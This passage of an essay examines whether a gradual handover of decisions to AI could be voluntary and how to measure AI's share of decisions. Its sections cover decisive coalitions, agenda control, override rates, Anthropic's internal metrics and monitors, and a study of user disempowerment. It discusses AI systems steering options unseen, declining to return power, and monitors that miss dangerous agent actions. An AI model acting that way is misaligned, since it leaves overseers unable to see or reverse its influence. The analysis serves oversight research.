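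He also decides alone, so he can stop at 300 if he resolves to. Northline could make the same resolution and go out of business because Southway didn't.

Not everyone agrees that the last setting is bad. Quinn stipulates that the man regrets reaching it, but Alexander would welcome some versions of a world governed by aligned AI. Someone who shares his view could see a series of small delegations as a slow route to a good place, and not be puzzled that people kept going.

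Finally, the self-torturer knew about all 1,001 settings when he agreed to wear the device, whereas the transport ministry's officials agreed only to let an AI system draft some assessments.

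## Whether a handover that nobody decided on can be voluntary

The officials who let an AI system draft their road assessments have not agreed to a handover that may follow, much as a patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to a later operation, even if each appointment leads naturally to the next. A handover, by definition, needs people who could have refused it, but being able to refuse is not enough for consent, because they may never learn that it is happening.

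Doctors, lawyers and philosophers disagree about the details of valid consent, but they usually require that people know what they are agreeing to, have an acceptable alternative, have the authority to agree, and do something that expresses agreement.

### Testing a gradual transfer

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill would warn him and let him decide. So people can consent to a risk without knowing the outcome. The transport ministry could consent to a 2 percent chance of never getting its planners back, provided that somebody had told it about the risk. The total risk is harder to know, because an official might fully understand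 the roads contract without knowing what the courts, banks and power companies were delegating in the same year.

The requirement of an acceptable alternative owes much to the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, she holds that a choice is voluntary unless a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. An objective standard of well-being determines what is acceptable. On this account, as Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, going without food or shelter is unacceptable, but merely disliking an option doesn't make it so. It also follows that someone can take a job non-voluntarily because they mistakenly believe the alternative is starvation, but someone who would have taken the job anyway takes it voluntarily, even if the alternative really was starvation.

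On this account, a choice can be involuntary even if nobody forces it. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review of Olsaretti's book, objects that she treats a worker who would otherwise face severe hardship like a man who hands over his money at gunpoint. But the account is useful for a gradual transfer, because competition can leave people without acceptable alternatives even if no one threatens them. It also gives different answers for different people. Northline's owners would earn less if they kept their managers while Southway delegated, but they wouldn't go hungry, so they delegate voluntarily. A lorry driver who will lose his house if he refuses to work under an AI manager probably isn't working under one voluntarily.

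Teslo met a man at an AI lab who sees no alternative to permanent AI rule, and who also fails the test. Mowshowitz's preferred alternative is not to build superintelligence. Governments acting together may be able to choose that, but no single voter or engineer can.

Some non-voluntary choices should still be allowed. Bornschein points out that if courts refused to enforce any contract that people signed for lack of an acceptable alternative, the very poor would find it hard to borrow or start a business. Similarly, a country with almost no human doctors might have no acceptable alternative to AI doctors, and withholding them would only make things worse.

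It may matter who made the alternatives so bad. Bornschein recounts the philosopher Gordon Barnes's case of a guide who offers to lead a lost stranger out of the desert. The stranger has no real choice, but the guide does nothing wrong. Olsaretti replied that it would be different if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages in return. Neither guide had stranded the stranger, so an AI company that offered its own system as protection against other people's superintelligence might be in a morally worse position than either of them if it had helped create the danger.

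Authority is a separate problem. The minister can delegate road planning, and the head of a hospital can delegate its rota, but neither has the authority to agree to all that everybody delegates, taken together. Even a parliament might not have it. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that the people give a legislature the power to make laws, not to make other legislators. Company executives have an even weaker claim to that authority. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a September survey that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Such distrust doesn't take away executives' right to sell software, but it makes it harder to say that they act for the public.

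That leaves the act that expresses agreement. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* suggests that people's constant use of AI is not a sign that they accept its growing role. In a survey of 5,154 US adults in the summer of 2026, 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority without human supervision. Nearly a third said that their job requires them to use AI. Asking a chatbot for a recipe, or using one because an employer requires it, does not express agreement to let AI decide who gets parole.

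Silence is even harder to interpret. Under the ministry's ten-day rule, the minister's silence counts as approval because she knows the rule and can object, but the towns that lose their railway stations never agreed to any such rule.

### Adding up voluntary acts

A defender of gradual transfer could still say that everybody agreed to their own part, and that there is nothing else to agree to. Nozick gave the best-known argument of this kind, using an example much more favorable to gradual change than his Tale of the Slave. A million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season $250,000 richer. Nobody voted to make him rich, but every fan got what they paid for and everyone else still has what they had before, so it is hard to see who could complain. If every customer, manager and minister freely chose an AI system for one job, perhaps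 nobody can complain about the combined result either.

This may be a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole has some property because each of its parts has it. A builder can lift every brick in a wall but can't lift the wall. The inference sometimes holds, since a wall of red bricks is red. But it fails for voluntariness in the case of the two freight companies, where each owner freely took every step and together they arrived at an outcome that both would have paid to avoid.

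The argument also relies on a broad sense of "voluntary". Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) discusses a definition on which people act voluntarily whenever they choose from the options in front of them, even when they give in to the threat of a beating. It raises the question of whether such acts can help legitimate the outcome. If they can't, the defender has to show that the individual choices were voluntary in a stronger sense, and the lorry driver's may not have been.

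Defenders have a good reply, though, which is that individual choices can add up to a voluntary outcome without a collective decision. English speakers once said "thou" to friends and "you" to superiors, and over a few centuries most of them dropped "thou". Nobody proposed the change or voted on it, yet it would be odd to say it happened against their will. Market prices, manners and cities arise in a similar way. If every collective outcome needed a collective decision to be legitimate, most of civilisation would be illegitimate.

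This shows that an outcome can be unobjectionable even if nobody chose it. It doesn't quite show that such an outcome is voluntary, and the example is mild, because English speakers have as much power over their language now as they did before. The death of a language is a closer comparison. Parents who speak a minority language sensibly decide to raise their children in the national one, which will help them find work. Each family chooses freely, but because so many make the same choice, two generations later only the old still speak the minority language, and a grandchild who wants to learn it has hardly anyone to talk to.

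Chamberlain's fans could change their minds and stay at home next season. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that great wealth might still give Chamberlain power over people who never bought a ticket. A transfer to AI is mainly a transfer of power over other people.

### Voting on the steps and voting on the whole

Critics of the AI companies often assume that a change this large needs a collective decision. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) writes of the attempt to build AI that can replace people: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Amodei accepts something close to this principle. In the reply that Castro reports, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

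The best argument for the principle is that some outcomes set the terms for all of people's later choices. People can avoid a new word they dislike, but not a change in who makes the laws. Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from the claim that no one can come under another's political power without consent. Once people have agreed to form a society, he says the majority may decide for it.

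Voting on every delegation might not be enough to make the whole handover voluntary. Suppose three parties of equal size vote separately on whether to delegate roads, courts and schools to AI. The numbers in this invented example are what each party thinks it would gain or lose.

| | Roads | Courts | Schools | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Party B | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
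| Party C | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Each of the three delegations passes by a majority of two votes to one. But every party would rather have none of them than all three, so they would have unanimously rejected the whole package if they had voted on it.

A vote on the whole handover is hard to time. Before the first delegation, nobody can describe the result well enough to put it on a ballot, and after the last one, a vote might change nothing.

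A standard for what counts as voluntary can also be too strict. David Hume observed in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that when England changed its line of kings after the revolution of 1688, a majority of seven hundred people decided this for nearly ten million. He estimated that in democratic Athens, not even a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had voted on them. Hume called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government, but thought it had hardly ever existed in full. If he was right, a rule that invalidates every change made without a proper collective decision would invalidate almost every government in history.

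So it is unreasonable to require purer consent for a transfer to AI than any state has ever had. But the successors of England's seven hundred gave the vote to far more people, who could then change what the seven hundred had done. If a transfer to AI can't be changed later, the case for asking everybody first is much stronger.

### Acceptance while people can still leave

Perhaps people don't need to decide on a transfer beforehand if they go on accepting it afterwards. Locke thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways gives tacit consent to its government for as long as they stay. Tacit consent suits gradual change because it doesn't require a founding moment. In a sense, a worker who can quit at any time renews the arrangement by turning up each morning, and a country that could dismiss its AI systems next month but keeps them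 might be renewing its agreement in the same way.

Hume's account of early chieftains could almost describe the transport ministry. At first a chieftain had no general authority and stepped in only when a particular occasion required it. People found this useful, so he did it more often, and they gradually got into the habit of going along with him. Hume was willing to call their acquiescence voluntary, "and therefore precarious", because they could withdraw it.

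Hume was much less willing to infer consent merely from the fact that people stay where they are. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. We might as well say, he wrote, that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by remaining there, although he could leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. In a similar example from Olsaretti, a woman lives in a city in the middle of a desert. No one stops her from leaving, but she would die on the way, so she doesn't stay voluntarily. A country that can switch off its AI systems only by closing its hospitals and cutting off its food is in roughly the same situation.

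Hume also thought that tacit consent requires people to believe the matter depends on their choice. People obey a new ruler out of fear or necessity, and over time they come to regard his family as the rightful rulers. Their acceptance is sincere, but the long rule has produced it. People who grew up with AI judges might accept them just as sincerely.

A defender can answer much of this by insisting on a real exit, one that people know about and can realistically use. But having an exit doesn't show that people accepted the step that closes it. Suppose a country can easily take its decisions back until the end of year 8, and a delegation in year 9 makes that impossible. Keeping the systems through year 8 shows only that people accept an arrangement they can leave, and keeping them after the delegation shows nothing about what people accept, because they have no other option.

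People might have accepted the handover in advance. If a captain announces that the ship will sail at noon, passengers who know where it is going and could live comfortably ashore agree to the voyage by staying aboard. But this kind of consent requires notice, which is impossible if nobody can tell which delegation to AI will make the handover irreversible.

Locke's theory doesn't support this step either. He held that someone who has consented only tacitly may sell their land and join another country, and that only an express agreement binds a person permanently.

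In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that society should not enforce a contract by which somebody sells himself into slavery, even if he expressly agreed to it. He reasons that we normally let people dispose of their own lives because we respect their freedom, but this contract gives up all future use of that freedom in a single act. The principle of freedom, he says, can't require that a person be "free not to be free". Nozick, however, thought that a free system would allow such a sale.

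Mill's argument is about what society should enforce, so it can't show that nobody would willingly sign a slave contract. It also applies less well to narrow handovers. An AI that prevented nuclear war and otherwise left people alone would hardly be a slave master, and people permanently give up particular options whenever they have a child. The argument is strongest against transferring the general power to choose and revise. Even then, refusing to enforce the transfer might achieve little, because a court can release a man from a slave contract, but after a complete handover the AI systems would be running the courts.

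### European integration

European integration is the best existing example of a gradual transfer that combines repeated consent with a tested exit. Six countries signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, which had no clause stating that European law would override national law. Flaminio Costa, an Italian lawyer who objected to the nationalisation of the electricity industry, later refused to pay a bill of 1,925 lire to ENEL, the new state company. In his case, *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the European Court of Justice ruled that European law takes precedence over national laws, including later ones. It held that the member states had accepted "a permanent limitation of their sovereign rights".

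No parliament had voted on that sentence in *Costa*. But the members later signed several more treaties without overturning the ruling, and the states that joined later, including Britain in 1973, could read it before joining. An employer who learns that an agent has exceeded his instructions, and decides to keep the deal anyway, approves it after the fact. By signing the later treaties, the members plausibly approved *Costa* in the same way, as long as they really could have refused.

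Voters sometimes did refuse. Denmark rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and accepted it a year later, after winning exemptions that included staying out of the euro. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005. Governments then put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which neither country submitted to a referendum. Irish voters rejected that treaty before approving it in a second vote. To a critic, this looks like governments repeating the question until they get the answer they want. Still, each refusal happened on a known date and forced governments to respond, and Denmark's changed the terms.

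In its 2009 Lisbon judgment, Germany's Constitutional Court tried to say how far the process could go. It let Germany ratify the treaty once parliament had strengthened its own role in European decisions. The court also named areas in which a democracy must keep enough room to shape its own affairs, including criminal law, the use of force, basic tax and spending decisions, social policy, and matters such as schools and religion. It held that Germany could not join a European federal state without a new decision by the German people.

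The judgment worked more like a rule about when to ask for agreement again than a definition of the exact point at which Germany would stop governing itself. The words "enough room" are too vague to define that point. In 2012, for example, the court allowed Germany to join a permanent rescue fund for the eurozone on condition that Germany's liability would not rise above about €190 billion without its further agreement.

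The Lisbon Treaty also added Article 50, under which a state that gives notice can leave after two years even without agreed terms. British voters chose to leave by 52 to 48 percent in 2016, and after several delays Britain left in January 2020, even though the limitation had been called "permanent". Other governments have now seen that a country can leave and what it loses by leaving, so their staying is better evidence that they accept membership than it was before any member state had left.

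Britain could leave the European Union partly because it had kept its parliament, courts, army and currency. It was less able to negotiate trade deals, because European officials had done that for more than forty years. The government had to build a new department, and it hired a New Zealander as its chief trade negotiator. Britain was able to restore this one lost skill because it could recruit from countries that still had it.

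A transfer to AI would probably have no treaty to ratify, no text for a court to interpret and no fixed notice period. Much of it would happen through purchases and software updates, which parliaments don't vote on. If every country delegated at about the same time, none could supply the experts another lacked. The European institutions, whose officials were people appointed by the member states, also let Britain leave. People could leave an AI system with comparable powers only if it was willing to let them go or too weak to stop them.

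A society could copy some of the European safeguards. It could make each grant of authority expire unless parliament renewed it, and hold a vote every few years on all the grants together. That would give people scheduled chances to refuse, but only while they could still run things without the AI systems.

### People not yet born

Hume remarked that if human beings succeeded one another like silkworms or butterflies, each new generation could choose its government afresh. But people are born and die continually, so there is never a complete generation to ask. A transfer to AI that took sixty years would outlast most of the adults who approved its first steps, and many people living under its last steps would have been children or unborn when it began. Locke denied that a father's agreement can bind his children. Hume, who disagreed with Locke on most of this subject, used the same point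 to argue against the idea that an ancient contract still binds the living.

Thomas Jefferson tried to turn this into a rule. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, he used mortality tables to calculate that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years, and proposed that every constitution and law should expire after that time. Madison replied that this would make government unstable, and that people who leave a law in place tacitly assent to it. But we can infer their assent only if they are able to repeal the law.

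All generations bind their successors to some extent, with debts, borders and nuclear waste, and parents make large decisions for children who can't yet consent. We usually judge such decisions by whether they serve the children's interests and leave them reasonable choices of their own. Someone as hopeful about aligned AI as Alexander could argue that a handover would at least serve future people's interests by making them healthier and safer. Waiting also harms people, including anyone who dies of a disease that the AI would have cured.

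However, if people today keep the power to decide, their grandchildren can still hand it over, whereas a permanent handover can't be undone. This difference isn't decisive, since a disaster in the meantime could leave no grandchildren to choose. But those who want a permanent handover have to defend it by its benefits, because the people who would live under it longest can't agree to it.

### What people say when pollsters ask

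Polls are evidence of whether people would consent to a handover, though they can't replace that consent. The most direct recent evidence is a Blue Rose Research survey of a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 American adults. According to the summary in *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026), 68 percent want humans to make all major decisions, 67 percent view an AI-run future negatively and 59 percent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The questions described futures that the AI labs would count as success, so respondents weren't just objecting to extinction. About four in ten, however, either accept a world run by superintelligent AI or aren't sure.

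Other polls cover human control more generally. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Few people seem likely to call this unimportant, and the question didn't include anything they would have to give up in return.

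AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more informative because it varied the alternatives. It surveyed 1,007 likely US voters online on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed. 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's was chosen by 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21 percent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

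This should make us careful with any single survey result. Teslo reports that 58 percent of Blue Rose's respondents would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but some of them might not have pushed it if a second button had offered strict rules. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five high-quality surveys for this reason. He found that wording matters, especially whether people can choose a middle answer, as 37 percent did in one Pew Research Center survey. But in all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

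The word "until" in the question about smarter-than-human AI also makes the answers ambiguous. Alexander and *AI 2040* support a handover only after people have solved alignment, and somebody who agrees with the survey statement could support or oppose that position. Blue Rose's questions come closer to testing it, though respondents may not have believed that the AI in question would be benevolent. All of these samples are American, while a handover would affect everyone.

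None of the surveys asked people to approve a long series of small delegations. The Rutgers survey came closest by asking about one kind of decision at a time. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 percent of respondents said that AI shouldn't be used in it at all. On hiring, another 34 percent would let AI assist but not decide. Those answers count against the view that the transfer is voluntary because people agree to each part of it. An employer may agree to let an AI system choose among job applicants, but that isn't evidence that the applicants agreed.

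## Measuring how much AI systems already decide

An AI system that rejects nine in ten job applicants before a manager sees the rest has some share in the hiring decision, whatever the applicants agreed to. The size of that share is hard to determine, because the manager chose everyone who was hired, but no person considered the applicants the system rejected.

In April 2026, the research organisation RAND published a method for measuring how much AI systems decide. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. They note that several theories predict a threshold beyond which people could no longer reclaim their decisions, but that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the approach to it.

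### Decisive coalitions

A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice, whatever everyone else wants. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three or more members form one. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Only the groups of three are minimal here, since a larger group could lose a member and still have a majority. There are ten ways to choose three members from five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions.

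Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. Suppose the transport ministry has a five-member committee that approves its roads, and replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
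| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There are always ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so each replacement changes only their composition. The first replacement causes the largest fall in the number of all-human coalitions, from ten to four, but the third matters more. With two AI members, the three humans can still pass or block anything if they agree. After the third replacement, the two remaining humans can't, but the three AI systems can if they agree. We can therefore locate a sharp threshold in a process of five equal steps without defining a vague phrase like "in charge".

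This line isn't necessarily a point of no return if the minister appoints the committee, because she can dismiss an AI member. If the committee chooses its own members, the three humans left after the second replacement could still vote the AI systems out. After the third replacement, the two remaining humans would need an AI system to vote with them.

The voting rule also matters. If approval takes four votes instead of three, people lose the power to approve a road by themselves at the second replacement, and the AI systems gain that power only at the fourth. In between, each side can block the other.

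The table shows only what people could do if they agreed. If they don't, they may lose much of their influence before the third replacement, even under majority rule. Suppose the AI systems always vote together, as copies of one model might, and each human is equally likely to vote either way. One AI system is on the winning side in 69 percent of votes, the same as any human member. Two are on the winning side in 88 percent, and three always are. An official who watched only for the point when humans could no longer win a vote on their own would miss this earlier loss of influence.

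Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people can lose decisions to AI. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide. In agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide.

Replacing a committee member combines disenfranchisement with enfranchisement, but each can also happen alone. If two of the five humans retire and nobody takes their seats, the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two. They are still all-human, but fewer people have to agree. If the ministry instead adds two AI systems to the original five humans, nobody loses a seat, but a majority now needs four votes. Only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are then all-human, whereas all of them were before.

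### Choosing the options

Agenda control is harder to count. Suppose all five committee members are human, but an AI system chooses which two of the ministry's ten proposals for a new railway they will vote on. The committee still has ten minimal coalitions, all human, so counting only the final vote would show no change.

Suppose a list ranks ten proposals, and a majority of the committee would always vote for the higher of any two. Given all ten, the committee would choose the first. But by choosing which two the committee sees, the AI system can get any proposal approved except the tenth. To get the seventh approved, it offers the committee only the seventh and the tenth.

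A more careful count would include the AI system. Three committee members can now be sure of passing a particular proposal only if the AI system puts it forward, so every minimal coalition consists of the AI system and three people. However, whoever does the counting has to know how the two proposals reached the committee. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", because people never learn about the options the AI left out.

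The ministry could measure how much the AI system decides by giving the committee all ten proposals on a few randomly chosen occasions. If the members regularly picked one that the AI system would have left out, the system would have been making much of the decision. This would take work, since somebody other than the AI system would have to prepare the full list.

Boudreaux says that people will no longer be in charge once AI has shaped all the options in front of them, which seems too strong. Civil servants shape nearly every option that reaches a minister, but she still has a good deal of power if she can send them back to find more. It probably matters more whether she can get options from anyone else. If her department, its outside consultants and the opposition all use the same AI model, they may all give her the same proposals.

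Some armed forces already face this problem. Their AI decision-support systems make recommendations about the use of force, and a person decides whether to follow them. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that such systems have escaped much scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that they preserve human judgement. According to the paper, the systems structure the choice before a person gets involved, then produce recommendations that are hard to verify under time pressure.

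Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, likewise reject the standard answer that no machine can use lethal force without human approval. They think that having a person approve or veto a particular strike at an AI system's prompting comes far too late in the process. If a coalition count covered only this last step, the officer who approves the strike would be a decisive coalition of one, and the system would appear to be entirely under human control.

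### One coalition that decides everything

In the RAND model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Its members can settle anything if they agree, and nobody can settle anything without all of them. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator in the technical sense, as in *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies the same concepts to combining several agents' beliefs. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society is from this end state.

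The number of coalitions doesn't show whether AIs are in control, which is how Boudreaux describes the end state. Three generals who rule a country by unanimous agreement also form a single minimal coalition, without any AI. Nine AI systems that rule by majority vote have 126 minimal coalitions, so by this count their country would be a long way from the end state, although its people decided nothing. The measurement therefore has to include who is in the coalitions, and a falling number of coalitions may be a better warning of oligarchy than of AI rule.

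The end state needn't be permanent either. Boudreaux gives three reasons why it might be: the AI systems might not choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. All three are plausible, but a coalition count can't confirm them because it only shows who can settle a question under the present rules. People's best chance of regaining the power to decide, *p*, also depends on whether they could change or break those rules. Moon and Boudreaux separately advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making.

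### Overrides, time and remit

Few institutions record who could outvote whom, so Boudreaux also suggests simpler measures: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time people have to decide, and whether an AI system has authority over one task or many. He cares more about the trends than about any single measurement.

A low override rate may mean that the AI gives good advice, or that people approve its advice out of habit. Suppose one ministry's AI system gives bad advice in 2 percent of cases, and officials catch every mistake. In another ministry, the system gives bad advice in 20 percent of cases, and officials catch one mistake in ten. If neither ministry ever overrides good advice, both have an override rate of 2 percent. But the first never acts on bad advice, while the second does so in 18 percent of its cases.

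Changes in the override rate can be just as misleading. If the second ministry's officials became twice as attentive, its rate would rise from 2 to 4 percent, but the same rise in the first ministry would mean that its AI system had become twice as unreliable.

To tell these cases apart, somebody has to check the decisions independently. Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray screens. A ministry could similarly mix a few bad recommendations in with the AI's and count how many its officials catch, as long as somebody withdraws the ones they miss before they take effect. It could also ask officials to decide some cases before they see the AI's advice. Boudreaux likewise sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

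Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for AI companies that would also help. They define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. By this definition, a person who approves a recommendation without understanding it isn't overseeing anything, even if she has rejected many others. They also distinguish the capacity for oversight from actual oversight, because a company with skilled reviewers and good monitoring tools may still decide that using them costs too much. One of their proposals is to check finished work for errors that reviewers missed, which they think would take companies more effort than their other oversight metrics.

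The time people have to decide is easier to measure, but it means little without the number of decisions they have to make. The minister's ten days would be ample for a decision about one railway. If the AI system sends her 200 decisions in that time and she works on nothing else for eight hours a day, she has 24 minutes for each. If it sends 5,000, she has less than a minute for each.

An AI system's remit is the hardest of the three to express as a number. Counting tasks would score a system that books meeting rooms, orders paper and schedules repairs above one that drafts the national budget. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping lists of what AI systems have permission to do, and separately tracking how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions. They don't think any single metric is enough. For example, they would be especially concerned if AI use in high-stakes decisions and the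 number of defects in AI-generated work rose together.

### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company introduced its coding tool in February 2025. The 80 percent figure is probably too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from automatic tools.

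Counting the lines of code an AI writes doesn't measure how much it decides about what the code should do. Anthropic's engineers still set the goals even when they no longer need to supply the method, and the company says that Claude remains much weaker at choosing which problems are worth working on. A line count also treats a thousand lines of routine cleanup as ten times as important as a hundred lines that change how the company trains its next model.

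But the engineers' control may be weakening in another way. They now receive code faster than they can review it, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they go into the codebase. If Claude both writes the code and finds its faults, an engineer who approves the result may be in much the same position as the minister.

Anthropic also reports something close to a falling override rate. Over a year, its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, and better work must explain some of the change. In a test with fixed correctness checks, Claude models made a small AI training program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

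But the company's main measure of success can't rule out that users are approving work out of habit. It counts a session as successful if another instance of Claude judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On this measure, success on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. If users had become less likely to notice mistakes, some of that rise might have happened even if the agent hadn't improved.

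Anthropic also tested whether the model or the researcher should decide what to do next. It took 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another instance of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would probably have done better in the first set and worse in the second. The ideal override rate in this kind of work was therefore well above zero, at least in early 2026.

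The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads comes closer to measuring decisions. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces it as one of three measurements meant to help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the 26 percent figure in September. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the share was below 1 percent in February, and that by August Claude was at least collaborating in more than 90 percent of the work. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

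To get these figures, Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI systems did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge rated each kind on a scale of no AI involvement, assistance, collaboration, AI-led work and full autonomy. In AI-led work, the level just below full autonomy, AI can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise.

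Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the step from collaborating to leading matters because an AI system that leads may make more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. But the scale doesn't require such decisions. If an engineer asks Claude to find out why a network is slow and Claude does everything else, Claude could count as leading even though the engineer chose the problem.

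The jump from under 1 to 26 percent in six months may also make the change look more sudden than it was. If Claude's part in many tasks grew steadily, many of them could have crossed the line between collaboration and leadership at about the same time. As in the problem of the heap, the change is gradual and the line is set by definition. And 26 percent of the work needn't mean 26 percent of the power, since a single decision to release a model could matter more than most of the 15,000 tasks combined.

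The oversight figures in IT之家's report show how little of the checking people now do. In August, an automated system examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000 before the agent could act. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. The low blocking rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate. It could mean that the agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the system often fails to recognise it. The people who read the 50 transcripts can't tell which, because they see only what the second system sends them.

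Outsiders can check only some of these numbers. Evaluators had unusual access to Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have, and to let them monitor metrics like these.

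METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but a company can speed up that much while people still make every important choice. That seems to have been roughly the situation in October. Globaia, an organisation that summarises METR's results, reports that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

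### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Companies test new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but not for their effects on human decision-making. Boudreaux told RAND that he and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to fill this gap. *Who's in Charge*, the study of disempowerment by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, is an early attempt to measure something similar among ordinary users.

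*Who's in Charge* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 2025, using a tool that protects users' privacy. It looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the person to act against their own values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person went on to believe or do.

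Severe cases were uncommon. The most frequent kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. But even at a rate slightly below one in 1,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases among them. The problem was concentrated in personal subjects, such as relationships and health, and was rarer in technical ones.

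In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner or prospect. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and specified what time to send them. Users appeared to send them with little or no change. A coalition count would not show a problem here, because only the user can send the messages.

The study can't show how much people's power over their lives has changed overall. Privacy restrictions limited it to single conversations, so it couldn't track whether someone asked for a little more help each month. It also doesn't count people as disempowered for forgetting how to navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, or for knowingly deferring to good advice. These exclusions make sense for individuals, but a society could lose a skill it needs to take decisions back from AI without any of its members counting as disempowered.

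The trend is uncertain too. In conversations on which users had submitted feedback, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know what caused the rise, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed over the same period. Delegation fell by a different measure, from Anthropic's economic research, which sorts conversations by whether people work on a task with Claude or hand it over. In November 2025, people worked with Claude in 52 percent of conversations and handed the task over in 45 percent, whereas handing over had been slightly more common in the previous report. New features may explain some of the change, but it shows that delegation doesn't have to increase with every new model.

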